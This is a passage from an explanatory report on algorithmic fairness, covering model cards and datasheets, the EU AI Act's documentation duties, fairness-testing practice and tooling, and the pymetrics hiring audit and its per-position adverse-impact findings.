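Group-specific cut-offs have the same legal problem as rule B, because they use each applicant's colour at the time of the decision. The proposal to apply MirrorFair to only one group also has this problem. A real difference between the groups is not always a defence. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

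Defenders of mitigation can answer that reweighing, Fair-SMOTE and an adversary use colour only in training. The finished program can run without it and would then pass the causal test. These methods are therefore easier to defend than rule B, but this defence may not be enough, because the bank would still have used colour to set the weights.

Simply deleting the colour field avoids that difficulty but leaves the proxies in place. All the methods compared here require data on the colour of at least some past applicants, so a bank that has never asked for it can't use them.

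## Model cards and datasheets: what developers fill in

A bank that repairs its own model knows which records it used and which gaps it measured. Many companies download a finished model from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and know only what the developer wrote down. Two proposals from 2018 set out what developers should write in datasheets, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models.

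### What the two documents ask for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, each of which comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover why a dataset was created and how it was collected, labelled, used and maintained. Several relate directly to discrimination. In answering them, creators describe the labels, explain whether the records are a representative sample, and give the size of any subpopulations the data identify. They also note anything about the data that could lead a future user to treat groups unfairly, and any tasks for which the dataset should not be used.

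Gebru and colleagues say dataset creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change their plans if an answer reveals a problem. For this reason, the researchers oppose filling in datasheets automatically.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, on matters such as the model's version, intended and out-of-scope uses, training data and test results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers break the results down by group and by combinations of groups, and they illustrate the reason with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women, because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory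 workers were all men.

### A failure that one accuracy figure hides

Suppose the bank is considering a ready-made loan model whose card reports only one result, an accuracy of 90.5%. The developer tested the model on 1,000 people who had all received loans whatever their score, so the developer knows who repaid. The full results look like this.

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Accuracy | Wrongful refusal rate |
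|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green men | 400 | 240 | 12 | 16 | 93% | 5% |
| Green women | 300 | 180 | 9 | 12 | 93% | 5% |
| Purple men | 200 | 100 | 5 | 9 | 93% | 5% |
| Purple women | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 570 | 56 | 39 | 90.5% | 10% |

The model refuses 60% of the purple women who would repay. They are only a tenth of the applicants, so these refusals barely affect overall accuracy. Separate tables for colour and sex would reveal a problem but understate it, since the wrongful refusal rate is 23% for all purple applicants and 17% for all women. The figure for purple women is based on only 50 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%, but even the lower end is far above 5%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend printing such intervals.

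This table could prevent discrimination at two points. The developer has to calculate its figures, and may find and fix the failure before release. If the developer publishes the model anyway, the bank can read the table and choose another model.

A model card can also rule out uses, to warn people off tasks for which nobody has tested the model. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a program that scores the toxicity of online comments, and the card rules out fully automated moderation. The developer of a loan model could similarly rule out screening tenants, but the card would not prevent a landlord from using the model for that.

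A datasheet can also help a later developer notice problems in the data. If it shows that every record comes from the bank's old town, a developer preparing the launch in the new town can see that purple residents with low savings are missing. If it describes the label as "the loan officer's decision", a reader has reason to suspect prejudice.

Documentation can also record gaps in testing. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists skin type as relevant but gives results only by age and gender, because the test photographs had no skin-type labels.

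The toxicity card is a less convincing success. It shows that the program's first version performed badly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", but users had found this problem before the card existed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have helped the team find it earlier, which is plausible but untested. They also acknowledge that a card's reliability depends on the person who writes it.

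### Do the documents exist?

There is stronger evidence that documentation exists than that it is complete or that it changes decisions.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers every model on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

### Are they complete?

Liang and colleagues then checked which sections the 32,111 cards contained.

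| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The limitations and evaluation sections, which matter most for discrimination, were missing from more than four fifths of the cards. This count understates how much was missing, because the researchers' software looked for keywords and could count a very short passage as a section. The average card had 191 words.

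Of the limitations sections, 30% discussed limits of the data and 27% discussed limits of the model. Some of these passages concerned bias, but others covered matters such as maximum input length. Given the share of cards that had a limitations section, at most a tenth of all cards discussed limits of the data or the model in one.

Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, the same omission as in the loan example. About 27% of these sections discussed results at all. That figure is probably too low, because the software removed tables, where developers often put their results, before it analysed the text.

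Developers may write down what they already have, which would explain the pattern. Anyone who has trained a model knows the settings they used, and 40% of the training sections listed them. Results by group take extra work and require test data that record people's race, sex or age. Some gaps are harmless, because many shared models are experiments or have nothing to do with decisions about people. But after adjustment for the type of model, the share of cards with a limitations section fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section rose by about 0.2 points.

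More recent figures are also low. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which developers reported information about bias for 18% and disclosed the training data for 14%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored inventories that software had generated from 97,940 model repositories. The model-card part of these inventories was 19.5% complete on average, the lowest of five categories. The software may have missed information that developers gave in ordinary prose, so the true figure could be higher. These measures are too different to show a trend since 2022, but none suggests that thorough cards have become normal.

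*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and found more complete technical information. Over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but about 60% gave out-of-scope uses and about 20% explained how to interpret the model's behaviour. The researchers picked the cards to cover a wide range of models, which may be why they found far more evaluation information than Liang and colleagues did.

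They had started with frontier models, the most capable available, and wanted to know whether the same documentation patterns held for other models. These scores don't show how fully leading developers report bias evaluations, because a developer can address a topic without publishing any results by group. A general bias score would not be enough for an employer, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to hiring decisions.

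### Prompting developers while they write

Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, which teams tended to avoid. The researchers moved those questions into the relevant stages of work and reworded others to require more than a yes or no. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones. They did not report how many more answers these changes produced, but the experience suggests that the layout of a form affects what people disclose.

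*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explores a related approach, nudging developers as they document their models. Nudges help developers who forget and may draw attention to a neglected section, but they can't supply results for purple women if the developer has no test data on them.

Two model-building tools that automatically insert an estimate of carbon emissions produced about 85% of the environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found. The same approach could work for fairness. If the test data recorded colour and sex, a tool could calculate the loan table and add it to the card, and a developer who wanted to hide the failure would have to delete it.

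Having a language model write the card is riskier. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented, which is a reason to leave less of that choice to them. But a language model that works from the code and a research paper can't supply results that nobody has measured. It could fill every section with plausible general remarks about bias, which would raise the card's completeness score without giving the bank any new information. It would also skip the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted from the people who collect the data.

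### Does anyone act on them?

The most direct evidence is an experiment by Liang and colleagues on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

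In the smaller batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is weak, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second upload and would have affected the comparison models too. The effect on downloads remains uncertain, given two such different results from 42 models.

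*Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a finding that the 1,000 most downloaded models have better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. Developers may document models more carefully when many people already use them, so this doesn't show that cards attract users.

Downloads are the wrong measure of whether a model card helps prevent discrimination. If the bank's card included the table by group, it should put lenders off, so a fall in downloads would suggest that the card had worked. A developer who hopes that a good card will attract users therefore has a reason to leave that table out. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge another deterrent, the legal risk that a datasheet may create for an organisation.

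There is little evidence on decisions inside companies. The manager in Boufaied and colleagues' interviews who used model cards still put other goals ahead of fairness, but that is one person's account. A better test would have many loan managers choose between two models, with a random half shown the results by group, and compare how often each half picked the model with the smaller gap. That test still would not show whether purple women received more loans.

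### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act makes much of this voluntary documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or decides whether they qualify for public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

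*Article 10*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the duties on data. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, so the bank should have to disclose that its labels record loan officers' decisions. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used and take account of where they live, so a bank that planned to open in the new town could not ignore the residents missing from its data.

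Providers must also keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include, where relevant, datasheets on the origin, selection and labelling of the training data. It must also include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. Most Hugging Face cards contain far less. Smaller companies may use a simplified version of the file.

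This file is mainly for regulators. Deployers instead receive instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider could interpret that phrase narrowly and leave out the table the bank most needs. None of these provisions sets a maximum gap between groups, so the bank would still have to choose its own threshold.

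The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out when organisations may use data on protected attributes to check for bias. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not require bias checks in those cases.

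It also lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain the documentation through the authority that supervises the system. An equality body could then read the technical file, compare results across groups and use them in an investigation. With voluntary cards, these bodies have no right to see what the developer chose to leave out.

All these duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into certain regulated products. The amendment postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring, credit and benefits software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products.

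Systems already in use by then are largely exempt. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank's loan model put into service in November 2027 would come under the rules only if its design changed significantly after the start date. Without such a change, the bank might never have to produce the file.

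## Fairness testing inside one software company

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in the summer of 2024 with 22 people at a South American software company about how they test for fairness. The company has 1,200 employees and sells to clients on four continents, in sectors that include finance and government.

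### Four projects and 22 short interviews

The 22 worked on four AI projects. One translates sign language into Portuguese text in real time, another recognises faces, and a third uses large language models in education. The fourth makes predictions for the oil and energy industry and builds digital twins, which are computer models of physical equipment. None is used to decide who gets a loan or a job, but the first three could easily work worse for some people than for others. For example, a sign-language translator trained mostly on light-skinned hands might misread dark-skinned ones. It is harder to say whom the energy project could unfairly disadvantage.

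De Souza Santos and colleagues began by sampling software testers, then widened the sample after learning that data scientists, programmers and designers also ran tests. The final sample included nine data scientists, four testers, four designers, three programmers, a researcher and a manager. The interviews took only 15 to 25 minutes each. In one question, the researchers asked participants to describe, step by step, how their project tested for fairness or bias. That wording may have encouraged participants to present any testing they did as fairness testing.

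GPT-4 Omni, a language model, first extracted passages about testing from more than 200 pages of interview transcripts. The researchers checked a random 20% of these passages against the transcripts, then grouped the passages into themes by hand. This check could catch misquotations, but not relevant passages the model had missed. The researchers also don't report how many people mentioned each theme, so the interviews show what happens at this company but not how often.

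### What the teams tested, and who did it

Some tests checked whether the software worked for different people. For example, one participant's team brought in people with different skin tones and watched how the algorithm responded to each. Other tests checked whether the model handled unfamiliar inputs well, or whether the training data were balanced. These checks are sensible, but a model that handles new inputs well can still perform consistently worse for one group.

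Participants mostly named accuracy, precision and recall as metrics, which reveal discrimination only when broken down by group. One participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced, and another ran experiments to look for bias against particular users. Several teams altered images or generated synthetic examples of people missing from their data. This may improve a model, but it doesn't test for discrimination unless someone compares the results before and after.

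Each project team made up its own procedure. Data scientists did most of the work, adjusting the model and trying again, while professional testers mainly helped define scenarios. As a result, the people who built a model usually also judged whether it was fair.

Several participants said they had not thoroughly tested how large changes in the data, such as different lighting, would affect their models. The invented bank's move to a new town was such a change.

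They described familiar obstacles, including too few examples of under-represented groups, too little time, and a lack of clear metrics and specialised tools. One spoke of "great pressure to deliver quick results". Some had never tested an AI system before, and some thought their team was too homogeneous to notice certain biases. Others complained that models gave made-up answers, which is a problem for any kind of testing.

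Most of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed also put deadlines ahead of fairness. The two studies are not fully independent, since Ronnie de Souza Santos worked on both, but other researchers have found similar results. According to Mim's overview, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 33 practitioners in three organisations, who had trouble choosing metrics and preparing data and needed more support from their employers.

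### Forty-one tools, two hours each

Participants said they lacked tools, although researchers have published dozens. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried to install and use 41 fairness testing tools from an earlier survey. They allowed two hours for each, about as long as they expected a working tester to keep trying, and succeeded with five.

The rest failed because of outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links or missing instructions. Themis was among the 41 but not among the five. The five were awkward to use. All required knowledge of Python and machine learning, and four had received no updates since the research behind them ended. None helped a tester design and run test cases for ordinary software. One of the five, Fairea, is the benchmark for mitigation methods and isn't a testing tool in the usual sense.

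The figure of five out of 41 probably makes the situation look worse than it is for a team that just wants a working tool. A tester who started with the popular toolkits would have had better luck than one who worked through the academic literature. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a widely used library of fairness metrics and mitigation methods, was not on the list, even though the reviewers had to install it to run one of the five. The tool they liked best was Scikit-fairness. According to Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, its developers renamed it Fairlearn, another of the best-known toolkits.

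In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) classified only 32% of 61 open-source fairness tools as active and found that 53% of projects had become inactive within three years. Tools backed by a company or other non-academic organisation were the most stable. Academic researchers have little reason to keep fixing a tool's code after they have published a paper about it.

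### What 155 practitioners say they do

Surveys reach more people than interviews but get shallower answers. For *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues collected 28 practices from the research literature and asked 155 practitioners how often they used them, how much effort they took and how much they improved fairness. They recruited the practitioners through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. To keep the questionnaire short, they split it into three, so only about 50 people rated each practice.

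The researchers then grouped practices with similar patterns of answers. "Mixed" in the table means answers were spread fairly evenly from low to high.

| Practice | Effect on fairness | How often applied | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the training data | Average to high | Towards high | Mixed |
| Searching the data for discrimination | High | Towards high | Average to high |
| Using interviews and surveys to set fairness requirements | High | Average | Towards very high |
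| Generating fairness tests | Towards high | Average | Mixed |
| Analysing a model's outcomes after release | Average to high | Mixed | Average to high |

The four most frequently applied practices all concern data preparation. Practitioners considered test generation useful and not especially laborious, yet they applied it less often. If they are right, effort alone can't explain why fairness testing is uncommon.

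Some of the answers may be unreliable. Respondents rated none of the 28 practices as having little effect, although mitigation methods often failed in Chen and colleagues' comparison. At most 5% of answers were "I have no idea", even though the list included quite specialised techniques. One of these was multitask learning, which trains a model on several related tasks at once, here to serve under-represented groups better. It was among the four practices that respondents said they applied most, but also among the three they rated as taking the most effort.

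Some respondents may have been rating how they ordinarily use a technique, not how they use it for fairness. People who train models often balance datasets, for example, but usually to improve accuracy. Voria and colleagues read the low number of "no idea" answers as a sign of expertise, but it could equally be a sign of overconfidence. Most respondents were under 31, and about 60% had one to three years' experience in their current role.

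### Toolkits and the box to tick

Practitioners who have a fairness toolkit may not use it thoughtfully. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to explain aloud how they would investigate whether a hospital could use machine learning to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 before. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, received a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task about the use of medical services.

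Before the tutorial, these ten did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether their models' outputs might be unfair, compared metrics and considered remedies. The toolkit may not account for all of this change, because they also answered questions about harm throughout the session. One said that the conversation had changed their view more than the software had.

The worry about box-ticking arises because some participants then calculated every available metric without asking what each one meant, and accepted the model once certain numbers reached a level that they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten beginners did this, as did four of the nine participants with moderate experience and two of the 11 with a lot. AI Fairness 360 has about 70 metrics, so a team that runs them all without a written requirement can usually find one that its model passes.

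A participant complained that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". Another thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was making people realise how difficult fairness is. Both can be true, depending on who is using the toolkit. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the task, whereas half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric. This doesn't prove that discussion helps, because the groups are small and people who already think critically may seek it out, but it does suggest that a tutorial on the software is not enough.

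### What public code shows

Interviews and surveys rely on what people say. Das and colleagues looked for direct evidence by searching GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Their search in March 2025 returned 1,885 candidates, but only 204 used one of the libraries. Many of the others mentioned a library in a comment, loaded it without using it, or used unrelated software with the same name.

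Of the 204 projects, 144 were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and toy examples. The other 60 addressed real problems, including keeping HIV patients in care, inspecting restaurants and approving credit. Das and colleagues sorted the projects mainly by their descriptions, so these 60 may not have been used to make actual decisions. One of the 204 projects called a function from Google's Fairness Indicators only to convert some data, which had no effect on fairness.

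Sixty projects is very few for a platform with more than 420 million repositories, but the count does not measure adoption in industry. Most of those repositories have nothing to do with decisions about people, and companies usually keep their code private. Das and colleagues also lowered the count by excluding real-world projects with a single contributor. Their examples include PyCaret and KServe, which other developers use to build and run models, so one project can make fairness functions available to many teams. The number of real-world projects is growing, though perhaps no faster than machine learning as a whole.

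The researchers also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' own pages. Users reported bugs and installation problems, which better software would help with. They also asked which method to use and struggled to work out what fairness meant in their case, and better software would do little to help them with either.

### Why so few teams use the methods

Poor tools can explain why nobody at the company ran Themis, but not why staff relied on overall accuracy, since comparing selection rates takes only a spreadsheet. The 41-tool review supports the poor-tools explanation, and *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) adds that many practitioners don't know the tools exist. But working toolkits are free, and the company's staff described a lack of tools, not failed attempts to use one.

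Missing demographic data better explains that. Comparing error rates by skin tone requires test images of people with different skin tones, and participants said such data were hard to get. But missing data can't explain the absence of causal tests, because those can use invented people.

The methods may also not fit the product. In Nguyen and colleagues' list, 27 of the 41 tools work on tabular data, such as loan applications, and only four handle images. All five tools that the reviewers managed to use are for tabular data, so none would have suited the sign-language, facial-recognition or language-model projects. For this company, that seems a stronger explanation than the difficulty of installation. Activity on open-source tools also suggests that fit matters. Interest in two industry projects for testing language models, LangTest and SafeNLP, surged in 2023 and 2024, as companies began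 to build products on such models. Credit approval is the kind of problem that the older tools were built for, and it was one of the most common real-world uses that Das and colleagues found, although it is also a standard classroom exercise.

Poor fit doesn't explain everything. A team can compare a face recogniser's errors across groups without any special tool, but somebody has to be responsible for doing it. At the company, data scientists checked their own models under time pressure, and testers had a minor role. The survey is also consistent with this explanation, since practitioners said they often worked on data, which is already part of their job, but less often applied tests they considered useful. Neither study compared teams with and without a responsible person, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

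The evidence on commercial and legal motives is the thinnest. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants said that an organisation has to value this work, for legal compliance among other reasons, before people can spend time on it. The published interview guide for the company study contains no question about clients or the law, so if no interviewee mentioned a client who demanded a fairness test, this may be because no client did or because the interviewers didn't ask. Most of Voria and colleagues' respondents came from Europe, where the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet started to apply.

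Interviews can't show which of these explanations matters most. Someone who lacks time, data and a suitable tool may truthfully name all three, but that doesn't show which one would make a difference if it changed. People may also find it easier to blame a deadline than to say their employer doesn't care. The closest thing to an experiment is Balayn and colleagues' tutorial, after which beginners started checking for unfairness within a single session. But the beginners had no product to ship, and a researcher was asking them about harm.

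## pymetrics: a hiring tool that passed its fairness tests

The startup pymetrics, founded in 2013, screens job applicants with online games. Unlike the South American company, where each team made up its own fairness checks, pymetrics had a numerical fairness requirement, a standard test before release, a second reviewer for each model and a contract with outside auditors. It later gave researchers the records of more than four million job applications. This is a rare case where we can compare a company's tests before release with its software's recommendations about real people.

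### From balloon games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 short games adapted from psychological experiments, or 16 if the employer wants extra tests of numerical and logical reasoning. One game, in which players pop balloons, measures how much risk they tolerate. Nobody wins or loses. The software records how people play and uses this to measure traits such as trust, processing speed and planning ability. The version that auditors examined in 2020 had 64 such measures.

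The employer chooses current employees who do the job well to play the same games. pymetrics then trains a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players in its database. The company uses at least 50 current employees for this, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The label is therefore "plays like our good employees", which is not quite the same as "would do this job well". If the employer has mostly hired and promoted green people, the model may learn to recognise how green people play, much as the bank's model learned the loan officers' prejudice.

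A separate test group is supposed to catch this. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the group as typically more than 10,000 earlier players who volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each racial or ethnic group and each sex. The model never receives race or sex as an input. The software tries many combinations of the game measures and checks how often each resulting model would recommend people from each demographic group. It looks for a model that predicts well and has an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

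Suppose a model recommends 50% of green players in the test group and 36% of purple ones. Its impact ratio is 0.72, so it fails. If dropping one measure of risk-taking raises the purple rate to 43%, the ratio rises to 0.86 and the model passes, perhaps with slightly worse predictions. This approach requires data on race only for the test group, which is convenient for a vendor because employers may not want to share such data about their own staff.

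Applicants normally fall into three tiers. Those who score at or above the 70th percentile are "highly recommended", those between the 50th and 70th are "recommended", and the rest are "not recommended". A model has to reach 0.8 at both cut-offs. If no model does, pymetrics releases nothing and goes back to the employer to reconsider which employees should serve as examples.

Before release, the data scientist who built the model fills in a checklist of over 100 questions, copies in figures such as accuracy and pass rates by hand, and explains any departure from the standard process. A second data scientist then reviews the work. The company says that after release it tests the model again on actual applicants and replaces it if it fails.

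### The 2020 audit

Four computer scientists at Northeastern University examined this process in the summer of 2020. They called their work a cooperative audit, which outsiders carry out with the company's knowledge and with access to its systems. They published the results in 2021 in a paper written with four pymetrics employees, who contributed to the background and discussion but, according to the paper, did not alter the methods or results. The auditors also wrote their own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues).

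pymetrics paid for the audit. According to the auditors' web page, *Algorithm Audits*, the money went to the university under a sponsored research agreement, and the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, signed a promise not to work for a competitor. The university received the full amount before the auditors delivered their findings, so payment could not depend on a good result. The auditors kept the right to publish after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they did not reveal their tests in advance. They defended taking the money on the grounds that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them. These are sensible safeguards, although the company still had a say in what the audit would cover.

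The auditors set out to answer five questions. They received eight notebooks, the documents in which pymetrics' data scientists write and run the code for a model. One was a blank template, and the other seven came from completed projects for employers. pymetrics chose five of the seven at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the employer had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

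| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for five racial and ethnic groups and two sexes |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, and they use no overt proxies such as postcodes |
| Can manipulated employee data get a biased model past the test? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Do safeguards protect against mistakes or misconduct by staff? | Yes, to a reasonable degree |
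| Do assumptions in preparing the data distort the test? | Not substantially, for the step they examined |

To answer the third question, the auditors acted as a dishonest employer who could supply any employee data. They considered, for instance, an employer who has one person play the games 50 times and presents the results as 50 employees. They also built a set of employees in which white men were heavily over-represented. The attack failed each time, because the search either found a model that met the rule or found none. This is good evidence that skewed training data alone won't get a model that breaks the rule past the test, but the auditors did not try changing the test group.

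The fourth answer depends on people, because the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. The protection came from the checklist and the second reviewer, so two data scientists would have had to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

For the fifth question, the auditors looked at how pymetrics fills in missing game results. Black players had more missing results than players in other groups, and the software replaced each one with the median for all players. This could have distorted the fairness test, so the auditors repeated it with six other ways of filling in the results. The model still met the rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

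### What the auditors agreed not to examine

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit had many exclusions. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, which they felt unqualified to judge, and they made no claims about customised models. According to Wilson and colleagues, an employer could have the company change which groups it tested or replace the four-fifths rule with another criterion.

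The audit's most important exclusion was monitoring after release. The auditors questioned whether the test group resembled future applicants, because it consisted of volunteers who had applied for other jobs in the past. pymetrics selected them to match on language, device and sometimes region. The company supplied data showing that the volunteers came from many countries and that it had built models for a wide range of occupations, which partly reassured the auditors. Wilson and colleagues wrote that their concern was "only valid up to a point", because the company claimed to retest its models on real applicants, but they had not audited that retesting.

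pymetrics' marketing paper, *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, makes broader claims. It mentions the audit and says the company complies with the four-fifths rule "to ensure equal employment for all gender and ethnic groups". It also promises "frequent checks" on real applicants. An audit of the code for a pre-release test can't support either statement.

### How an average hides a gap

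A vendor that screens applicants for hundreds of jobs can calculate each group's selection rate across all the jobs combined or separately for each job. The combined rates can hide a gap, as with the bank's two towns. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job.

| Job | Green applicants | Green recommended | Purple applicants | Purple recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
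| Finance | 500 | 300 (60%) | 200 | 80 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 500 | 300 (60%) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 0.93 |

The pooled ratio of 0.93 is well above 0.8, but the finance model fails badly. If it had recommended purple applicants at the same rate as green applicants, 40 more of them would have got through. Most purple applicants applied for the warehouse job, where there is no gap, so pooling the results makes the gap in finance look smaller. If the warehouse model recommended 65% of purple applicants, the pooled rates for both groups would be 60%, but this would not help anyone who wanted the finance job.

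The US hiring guidelines call for a separate assessment of each job, which makes sense because an employer fills one job at a time. But this leaves fewer people in each comparison, so chance matters more. The usual check is to calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. For the finance job, p is 380/700, or 54%, and z is 4.8. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, z would be only 1.5, and the ratio of 0.67 would not count as adverse impact.

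### What 4.2 million applications showed

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. On the company's advice, the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants.

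pymetrics' own researchers had earlier published an analysis that found no racial gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny. Their figures combined all positions and employers. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled the data, but not when they examined each position.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
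| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The corresponding share of Asian applicants was 18.5%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, wrongly presents the share of applications as a share of applicants, reporting that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions.

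If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people. Dividing those numbers by each group's applications to the affected positions gives average gaps of 29 and 25 percentage points. Closing the gap in the 82 positions alone would raise the overall selection rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the pooled white rate.

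Pooling positions by type of work still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after correction. Adverse impact was less common in sales jobs, where two of the 64 positions showed it.

The release tests also did not cover combinations of race and sex. When the researchers compared these smaller groups, they found that 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's had gone to positions with adverse impact against their group. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which is the benchmark for the other groups.

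### Correcting for chance and missing data

If no position had a real gap and each test had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 19 of the 772 positions would still look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence for each position so that, on average, no more than 5% of those flagged are false alarms, or about four of the 82. The uncorrected figure of 136 may also matter, because a regulator investigating a single employer has no reason to correct for hundreds of positions elsewhere.

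Even with the correction, the test probably exaggerates some gaps, because it always compares a group with whichever group did best at that position, and a small group can come out on top by luck. But the same procedure flagged only four positions as disadvantaging white applicants, and luck is unlikely to explain average gaps of 25 to 29 points.

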